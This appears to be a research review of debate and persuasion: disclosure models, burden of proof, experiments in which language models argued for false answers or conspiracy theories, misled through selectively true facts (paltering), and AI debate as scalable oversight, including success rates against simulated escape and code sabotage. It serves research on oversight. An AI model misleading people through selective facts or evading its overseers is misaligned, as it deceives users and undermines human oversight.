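No other rules for one argument and one reply do better. Each of A's five possible openings wins only if the reports B could use to answer it also favour A. There are ten cases where exactly three reports favour A, so for A to win all of them, as it should, some openings must win in more than one case. An opening can do that only if two favourable reports are enough, but then A also wins wrongly when only those two reports favour A. With two such pairs, A can win at most nine of the ten cases, so there are at least two mistakes in A's favour and one in B's. With fewer pairs,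 A wrongly loses more of the ten cases, and three or more pairs cause at least three mistakes in A's favour.

The best rules also treat equally informative facts unequally. In the table, neither Monday nor Wednesday answers the other, so if A cites one first and B replies with the other, A wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal set of rules has such a pair. Kovařík and Carey consider it a warning sign when the verdict depends on the speaking order, but here the best rules for using two facts include some dependence on order.

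People seem to think some replies fit an argument better than others. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students to choose the best reply to evidence that the level of education was falling in Amsterdam. The options were four cities where it was rising, including Brussels, Cairo and Manila, and 78% of the students chose Brussels, although its location was irrelevant to the question.

Real judges would struggle to apply the table, however, because nothing about the weekdays explains it. People could more easily remember a rule that divides the cities into Far Eastern ones and others, and requires a reply to use a city from the same group. With two Far Eastern cities and three others, this rule produces seven mistakes, while the one-speaker rule described earlier, which requires two favourable facts from the same group, produces four. So adding a rival can make the judge less accurate if the rules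 for replies have to be simple.

Allowing advocates to admit unfavourable facts removes the remaining mistakes. When Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour A, A can admit that Thursday favours B, and under the rules B must then show that Monday, Wednesday or Friday also favours B. B cannot, so A wins a case that it lost under the rules in the table. If the rules set a suitable reply to every opening statement, the judge always decides correctly after hearing two true statements. The debate takes no longer than before, and A has a reason to admit an unfavourable fact because the admission wins the debate.

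### Who should lose when neither side proves its case

A judge may also have to decide after both sides run out of evidence, and a sceptical judge can consider which side was more likely to have some. Suppose a homeowner claims that a builder's work is defective, and the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. If the work is defective, the homeowner can prove it 30% of the time. If it is sound, the builder, who keeps detailed records, can prove it 90% of the time. Neither can prove a false claim.

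If neither side offers proof, the work is probably defective. Both sides stay silent in 70% of cases where the work is defective and in only 10% of cases where it is sound, so their silence raises the chance of a defect from 50% to 87.5%. The judge should therefore place the burden of proof on the builder, who is better informed.

| Judge's rule when nobody offers proof | Share of all cases the judge gets wrong |
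|---|---|
| Rule against the builder | 5% |
| Toss a coin | 20% |
| Rule against the homeowner | 35% |

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared this kind of contest with an arbitrator who investigates alone. He found the contest strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is as well informed as the two parties are on average, because the arbitrator in a contest can place the burden of proof effectively. In the example, an investigator who found the truth 60% of the time (the average of 30% and 90%) and guessed otherwise would be wrong in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the contest.

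The whole gain in this example comes from the difference between the parties. If each could prove a true case 60% of the time, the contest would also be wrong in 20% of cases. The judge must also know which party is better informed, because putting the burden on the wrong one would be worse than tossing a coin.

### How disclosure differs from catching a lie

The economic models and the computational theorems both require that the debaters have opposed interests and that the judge can check their statements. In both, rivalry leads the debaters to do work that the judge would otherwise have to do. But in the computational theorems, the false side has to make a false claim somewhere, and the true side leads the judge to it. In the economic models nobody makes a false claim, so the true side wins by showing what its opponent left out.

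A judge may need to check only one step of an enormous argument to catch a lie. But if debaters can only disclose true evidence, a naive judge has to see enough of it to reach the right verdict, which can mean nearly all of it. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the debate in which one side may claim three facts without proof always produces the right verdict and needs at most one check. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a model by Lipman and Seppi in which debaters can lie but risk severe punishment. In that model, a small amount of proof is enough to support an equilibrium in which the listener believes a claim unless the opponent refutes it.

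The two kinds of theory also make different simplifying assumptions. In the economic models, the judge may have limited time or ignore the debaters' motives, but can work out what any piece of evidence implies. Such a judge would know at once whether RSA-2048 is prime, because the answer follows from the number alone. In the PSPACE theorem, the judge has limited computing power, but the answer follows from the question and the judge's own rules, so neither debater holds private evidence. A dispute over a company's accounts could involve both documents that only one side has and a long chain of reasoning about what they show.

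## How true, false and selectively true arguments persuade

In both the theorems and the economic models, the true side wins because it can answer its opponent. But truth might also help before anyone replies, if people find true arguments more convincing than false ones. Researchers have tested this by having listeners hear one persuader with no opponent. Truth helped a lot in some experiments and not at all in others. Most of the difference seems to come from what the listeners already knew and whether the persuader could make things up.

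### How much people expect the truth to help

Most people expect others to believe the truth more readily than a lie, even when the words are the same. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 1,011 Americans to imagine a car seller who says their dog never travelled in the car. 46% thought the buyer would believe the seller if the claim was true, and 27% if it was a lie. For a dinner guest who says the food was good, the figures were 98% and 71%.

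Gneezy and Serra-Garcia tested whether people can predict how much more convincing they are when they tell the truth. They had 100 students each record two 30-second videos, one describing a real story from the *New York Times* and one describing a story the student had made up. Students could earn $10 for each video that convinced a viewer. The 193 viewers knew that half the videos were false and could earn money by judging them correctly. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. Viewers actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, a difference of about 4 points.

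Expecting a lie to be less convincing also seems to make people more honest. In a further experiment with 276 students, some could earn $20 for a false video or $10 for a true one. Among those who were paid only if they convinced a viewer, 67% chose to tell the truth, compared with 18% of those who were paid either way. This suggests that most students were willing to lie, and that many in the first group told the truth because they thought a lie would fail. That can't be the only reason, because at the success rates they expected, lying would still have earned them more on average ($10.20, against $6.70 for the truth). Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think a moderate dislike of lying and of risk could explain the rest.

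The videos tested lie detection more than argument, because viewers could not ask questions and had little to judge by except the speaker's manner and what they remembered of the news. Still, the students' intuition about their own videos was mostly wrong, so the common feeling that truth is easier to defend is weak evidence that it is.

### Messages written to be true

Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, found a more consistent advantage. They ran four experiments with 4,607 participants. In two, participants wrote and judged persuasive messages, and in the other two the aim was to attract attention. Some messages came from people and some from language models. Messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false, and people were more likely to share them. Persuasion depended mainly on how true a message seemed, while sharing depended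 more on positive emotion and social engagement.

If truth persuades because readers recognise it, they must be able to tell true messages from false ones, and with news they often can. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen true item would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. People were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news.

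These results may not carry over to a debate. Fact-checkers had already identified the false news as false, and nobody defended it when a reader had doubts. Fay and colleagues sorted messages by whether the writer meant to tell the truth, but a debater can defend a wrong answer using only true statements. According to PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, Fay and colleagues' participants came mainly from Western, educated backgrounds, and the experiments did not examine repetition or source credibility.

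### The head start that a true answer has

When listeners already know something about a question, a persuader arguing for the true answer will succeed more often, even without saying anything useful. An experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this advantage can be.

Researchers recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when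 the quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 43 points. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%, a gap of 50 points. But there would be a gap of 40 points even if the persuader said nothing, because people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time.

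The effect of the arguments is clearer from the change in accuracy:

| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

Measured in percentage points, arguing for the truth gave neither kind of persuader an advantage. (The paper's accuracy figures do not exactly match its figures for how often people chose the persuader's answer, so the comparison with the 40-point gap is approximate.) However, only about 30% of answers would have been wrong without persuasion, so true arguments had less room to change accuracy. Claude's true arguments corrected a net 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, and its false arguments made wrong a net 22% of those that would have been right. On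 the log-odds scale, which adjusts for the limited room, the two shifts are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.65. Whether truth helped Claude's arguments therefore depends on the scale.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, produced results less favourable to the truth. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6% when the model argued for right answers and fell to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. The fall was larger than the rise in both percentage points and log-odds.

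Quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who accepted its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points over the whole quiz, while the share who accepted its right answers did not clearly fall. Neither share changed when the persuaders were human.

### When the listener is already confident

Jones, Wong and colleagues measured the listener's starting point directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions that many people get wrong. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting.

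In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and rated their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain). They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to give false information. In the final conversation, the model always argued against an answer the student had given with little confidence. It succeeded 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

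Truth did much better when listeners started out confident. The table covers only conversations in which the persuader disagreed with the listener.

| Conversation | Persuader | Listeners' average initial confidence | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, final | GPT-4.5 | 21 | 76% | 82% |
| Experiments 1 and 2, opening | GPT-4.5 | about 92 | 84% | 57% |
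| Experiment 4, final | GPT-5 | 90 | 78% | 63% |
| Experiment 4, final | Another participant | 90 | 65% | 33% |

In the fourth experiment, mentioned earlier, which recruited 263 listeners online, the advantage of arguing for the truth was significant for human persuaders but not for models. GPT-5's advantage narrowly missed significance, and the difference between the human and model advantages was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that truth helps people more than it helps models.

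Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations with language models to separate the effect of listeners' confidence from other differences between the experiments. They estimate that among listeners with a confidence of 50, the models succeeded 83% of the time when arguing for true answers and 82% when arguing for false ones. At a confidence of 90, the estimates were 77% and 60%. Higher confidence made listeners who were wrong only slightly harder to persuade, but made those who were right much harder to persuade. The advantage of arguing for the truth therefore came almost entirely from listeners who already had the right answer and were sure of it. Jones and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirming.

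They suggest that unsure listeners may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad argument. This fits with the third experiment, in which some of the 420 participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. These messages succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false, even though the listeners were mostly confident. In conversations, true answers succeeded 81% of the time and false ones 48%. The true answers were evidently no more plausible in themselves, and had an advantage only when the listener could examine the reasons for them.

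Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They gave 21% of their initial answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and 45% of those were wrong. Confident, correct answers therefore made up about 12% of all initial answers. When listeners lacked such an answer, they had much less protection against a false argument.

A judge in a debate will usually be unsure of the answer, or the debate would be unnecessary. These results suggest that arguing for the true answer helps little when the judge is unsure. But debaters who keep dividing a question can reach a small one that the judge can answer confidently, such as whether 9 is prime. If confidence has the same effect there, truth should help more at the end of such a debate than at the beginning. It would still not help where the judge is confidently wrong.

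#### How well persuaders defend a falsehood

The advantage of arguing for the true answer depended partly on whether the persuader believed it. In the fourth experiment, human persuaders had also answered the questions themselves. When persuader and listener really disagreed, the persuader won 56% of the time with a true answer and 43% with a false one, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had originally agreed and the persuader had to argue against their shared answer, the persuader won 74% of the time with a true answer and 26% with a false one. People seem to defend a falsehood much better when they believe it, so a debater who is honestly mistaken may mislead listeners more than one who is lying.

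GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in only 1 of 1,467 where their answer was true. The sourdough question accounted for almost half of these concessions, because it is hard to argue that something that doubles every day reaches half its final size on day 5. When Jones and colleagues left out conversations with concessions, the models' overall truth advantage was no longer quite significant, although the effect of confidence remained. With the two most troublesome questions removed, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. If newer models are better at sticking to a position, the advantage that comes from these concessions may disappear.

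#### Whether a record of bad advice protects the listener

Listeners can resist a false argument without becoming suspicious of the persuader. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had argued for four wrong answers then succeeded in 61% of final conversations, compared with 95% for one that had argued for four right answers. In the second experiment, the 128 participants got no such feedback, and the figures were 89% and 90%. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did grow more wary of Claude's wrong answers, so feedback may not always be necessary. But a judge who depends on feedback will need someone else, such as an opponent, to show when a debater has been wrong.

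### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A larger test did not include the kind of listeners for whom truth helped most in those experiments, because the researchers deliberately chose people who were unsure. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about. They kept only people who rated its chance of being true between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told either to promote it or to argue against it. A total of 2,724 people took part across three experiments.

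In the first, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second used the standard model with 814 people, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The gap between the rise and the fall was not significant in either case, so truth had no average advantage.

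Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories higher (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said they had learned more from them. One likely reason is that they had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the arguments for those theories matched part of what they thought.

Arguing for the truth produced large shifts in belief more often, a difference the averages don't show. Arguments against the conspiracy theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for arguments in favour. Arguments in favour more often produced a small shift. It seems easier to persuade people that a conspiracy theory might be true than to convince them that it is. Only shifts large enough to change the verdict would matter to a judge who must name a winner.

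Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect proxy for false claims. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some are true, although they chose the topic because most are very doubtful.

### Misleading people with true statements

The persuaders in these two conspiracy experiments could invent evidence. Forbidding this would protect listeners only if persuaders need invented evidence to be persuasive. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news articles written by language models. Some articles were favourable to their subject and others unfavourable. Within each group, some used only selected facts from mainstream reporting, some exaggerated, and some included made-up claims. Lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of selected facts. Training an AI adviser never to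 lie may therefore not be enough to make it safe, because it would still choose which facts to report.

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues repeated the test with 818 people, but told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief in it by 11.2 points, while arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.8, so truth had a clear advantage under this restriction. The instruction had worked, since a fact-checking model rated the claims on both sides as almost equally accurate, at 90 and 91 out of 100.

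However, much of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations, and in many of them the model began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. For the overall average to be 4.8, the other conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points. The paper describes this as a 67% reduction from the second experiment, but its averages imply that about two thirds of the effect remained. Costello and colleagues also compared these conversations with similar ones in which the model argued against the theory, and found a truth advantage of only 3.2 points.

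A persuader that used accurate statements and kept to its task could still mislead people considerably. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suspicious facts, leave out their context, or put two facts side by side so that they seemed connected. Even when it was allowed to make false claims, it could often persuade people without them. In the first experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory still raised belief by 13.4 points.

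An adviser that never lies is therefore safest on questions where few true facts favour the wrong answer. The puzzles Jones and colleagues used may be like this. Their persuaders almost always made false claims when defending a wrong answer, and used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. This may be because lying was allowed and easier, but it is also hard to think of true facts suggesting that a doubling starter reaches half its size on day 5. Questions about news and politics have far more true facts on each side.

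Selective truth is also hard to identify consistently. When two of Jones's co-workers coded a sample of conversations for 14 features, they agreed least about which statements were misleading. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with a typical 0.62 for the other features. A judge who penalises misleading statements would have to identify them too, probably in less time.

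### Why more persuasive models made more false claims

A model trained to persuade may not stay accurate, even if selected facts can work as well as lies. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues with 76,977 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The issues were matters of political opinion and usually had no correct side, so the experiments show whether false statements help a persuader, but not whether a true conclusion does.

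The most effective approach was to give people a lot of information. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But this second instruction made the strongest models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a listener would have faced nine or more inaccurate claims instead of about two.

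Selecting for persuasiveness had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the persuading model use that reply. For Meta's Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false claims. Training debaters to win a judge's approval also selects for persuasiveness, but in a debate an opponent can point out the errors.

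The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. It is more likely that models make more mistakes when they produce many facts quickly.

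Persuasiveness and accuracy also need not conflict. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion stayed about the same. A developer who rewarded accuracy might therefore make a model only slightly less persuasive. On a question with a correct answer, the reward would help the true side only if the false side had fewer facts to draw on.

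### Why the results differ

Differences in what listeners knew explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. People reading the news can compare a story with what they already know, and Fay and colleagues' readers responded mainly to how true a message seemed. Viewers of the student videos had almost nothing to compare them with. Costello and colleagues excluded everyone with a firm opinion, which removed the kind of confident, correct listeners who produced nearly all of the advantage in Jones and colleagues' combined analysis.

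Truth can still have an advantage when listeners are unsure. Costello's third experiment used the same kind of unsure people as the first two, and the true position had the advantage once the model could not invent evidence. A persuader who can invent evidence can make a false case look as well supported as a true one to someone who cannot check it. When the persuader can use only real facts, the quality of the case depends more on which side those facts favour. The advantage will be small on topics where both sides have plenty of usable facts, as in Allen and colleagues' articles.

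The persuader's skill also matters. In the quiz, people chose the persuader's answer more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human, by 3 points when the answer was right and 10 points when it was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 outperformed human persuaders by 13 points with true answers and 30 points with false ones. Some of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, because true answers leave less room for improvement. The pattern is still a reason to expect a smaller truth advantage with models stronger than these, which date from 2024 and 2025.

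The listeners also knew less about the persuader than a debate judge would, who knows that each side is arguing to win and can allow for what it leaves out. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, and Liu and colleagues warned that its input might not be helpful, but participants in both studies didn't know which answer the persuader was instructed to defend, or why.

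None of these persuaders faced an opponent during the conversation. The closest case was a follow-up to Costello and colleagues' first experiment, in which people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory talked to a second AI system that rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But the researchers had first told participants that the earlier system had misled them, whereas a debate judge isn't told which side to distrust.

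## How often the true side wins in debate experiments

Researchers have also run debates in which an opponent answers before the judge decides. The true side has won most of these debates, but hearing them has not always made the judge more accurate.

### Turning a win rate into a difference in skill

When a debate has two possible answers and one is correct, the judge's accuracy and the true side's win rate are the same number. If the debaters are equally skilled, one way to judge the size of the true side's advantage is to ask how much more skilled the false side would have to be to win half the time. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, gives a scale for this. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins:

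win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Turned around, the formula gives the difference that corresponds to a win rate:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 0.477, and multiplying it by 400 gives a difference of about 190 points. To win half the debates, the false side would need a debater 190 points stronger, one who would win 75% of debates if neither answer had an advantage. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 70 points, and 90% to 382. These points measure the same log-odds as in the dispute over the letter, with log-odds of 1 equal to 174 points.

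*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al.) applied this scale to language models, giving each debater one rating for defending true answers and another for defending false ones. Suppose Alice is rated 95 with a true answer and −95 with a false one. Bob is rated 190 points higher in each role, at 285 and 95. When Bob defends a false answer against Alice, both are rated 95, so each wins half the time. When they swap sides, Bob wins 90% of the time. This example assumes that extra skill helps equally in both roles, which need not be true.

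Some of the true side's advantage may come from what the judge already knew. If a judge alone would choose the right answer 70% of the time, that accounts for 147 of the 191 Elo points equivalent to a 75% win rate, and the debate adds only 44. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the same arguments shift a judge's log-odds by the same amount whatever the judge's initial odds.

### Pixels and short arguments

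In Irving and colleagues' 2018 digit game, the true side won 88.9% of debates with six pixels, an advantage of about 361 Elo points. With four pixels, it still won 85.2%, even though the judge's accuracy with random pixels fell from 59.4% to 48.2%.

Having the last move helped the true side much more when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. In that case, the true side won 81.5% of the six-pixel games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar did have to name a digit, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%. In Elo terms, moving second gave the true side an advantage of about 130 points in the first case and about 50 in the second.

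In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers could attach up to three short quotations, and earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The 194 human judges had 90 seconds with the whole passage. Depending on the condition, they saw the passage alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

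The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the opposing argument. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was why the arguments hadn't helped, and added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them. The lack of rebuttals therefore didn't fully explain the earlier result, at least for judges who were in a hurry and could look at the story themselves.

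### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the debate continue until the judge chose to stop it. They also recruited better debaters; 12 of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Software marked every genuine quotation, so debaters could quote misleading passages but could not pass off invented ones as real.

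Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the sessions with a single human adviser. In 91% of the debates, their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%, so nearly all of the true side's advantage of 288 points came from the debate. With 154 debates, the margin of error puts that advantage between roughly 220 and 380 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because some debates shared a story, a question or a judge.

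In 46% of the debates that the false side won, the true side had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. The false side may also have missed its best strategy in some of the debates it lost. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such mistakes are hard to identify, because one would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

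When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, so an opponent did not help. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

Khan and colleagues got better results from language models a few months later. They used the same collection of stories and again hid the text from the judge. Their strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading these debates, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For language model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

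#### Whether more persuasive debaters help the judge

Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' skill affects the results. They created 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models, mainly by varying how many versions of each argument a model could choose from, and held a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Nearly all debaters earned higher ratings when arguing for true answers than for false ones, and the difference grew with overall skill. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the judge reached more accurate verdicts with the more persuasive debaters.

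With a single adviser, the effect was the opposite. As advisers became more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Greater persuasiveness therefore made the judge more accurate only when there was an opponent. This result supports the proposal to train AI systems by debate more directly than a high win rate does.

One possible reason is that stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations in the transcripts, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Debating well in this game partly meant finding relevant passages, and a story normally contains more passages that support the right answer than the wrong one. Greater debating skill might not help the true side where there is no text to search. The improvement also stopped fairly early, since choosing among 32 versions of an argument was no better than choosing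 among 16.

### When the judge already has something to go on

Outside these experiments, a judge usually has some knowledge or a prior opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judge whether claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in AI debates, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Having an opponent clearly helped, but most of the true side's 70% win rate reflected what the judges believed before the debate.

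The table applies the earlier subtraction to these results.

| Experiment | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy with debate | True side's total advantage (Elo points) | Part added by the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 84% | 288 | 288 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 78% | 220 | 220 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 88% | 346 | 276 |
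| Khan and colleagues, language-model judges | 48% | 76% | 200 | 214 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% | 70.1% | 148 | 54 |

The first four rows come from debates about fiction that the judge could not read. The much smaller gain in the last row might be due to the judges' prior beliefs, the subject or the debaters, all of which also differed.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the same models on several kinds of task, using 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge had the same information, so the judge's only possible disadvantage was being less capable. The last collection used images that both the debaters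 and the judge could see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

When judges couldn't see the article, debate made all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than they were unaided. But every judge was more accurate when it read the article than when it relied on debate.

Where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

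| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, when nothing was hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters no more capable than itself. On this reading, debate helps when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, but only one of the two results for such judges shows a benefit, and it is modest. They also suspect that developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge debates, so extra training in judging might improve the results.

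In Kenton and colleagues' tournament, all the debaters had higher ratings when arguing for true answers than for false ones. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the true side therefore had an advantage even on tasks where the same model would have been more accurate without a debate. A judge that would answer most questions correctly on its own will usually pick the true side, even if it's the false side's arguments that change its answers. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues also found no clear sign that the true side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill, so the encouraging trend that Khan and colleagues found may be specific to debates about texts the judge can't see.

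#### Oversight across larger gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the capability gap between judge and debaters more systematically. They modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, paired many judges with many debaters, and compared the results with each model's Elo score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. On three of four question collections, more capable judges did better, but wrong verdicts were about as common with more capable debaters as with less capable ones. This would be expected if extra skill helps both debaters about equally.

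The calculated chance of successfully supervising a model 400 points above the judge was 51.7% with debate, compared with 13.5% for a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for finding sabotage in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. These figures are for the best chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed.

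Debate did best by far, but it also has the highest baseline. A judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, so if the chain has only one step, 51.7% is barely better than chance. The 400 points also measure how much weaker the judge is than the debaters, not how much stronger the false side must be than the true side to win half the debates.

### Whether a critic gives a weak judge better information

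When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, each wrong approval rewards a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes these verdicts more accurate when no information is hidden from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy of the model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

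The critic had no assigned side, so it could agree with a wrong solution, in which case no one argued for the correct answer. The results therefore do not give a win rate for the true side. But they avoid a weakness of the earlier comparisons with consultancy, in which the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%, because it never catches a mistake.

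| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | How often the judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
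| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was without the critic. After hearing the critic, the judge scored within 3 points of it. Wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. The judge didn't need to be able to solve the problems; Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own.

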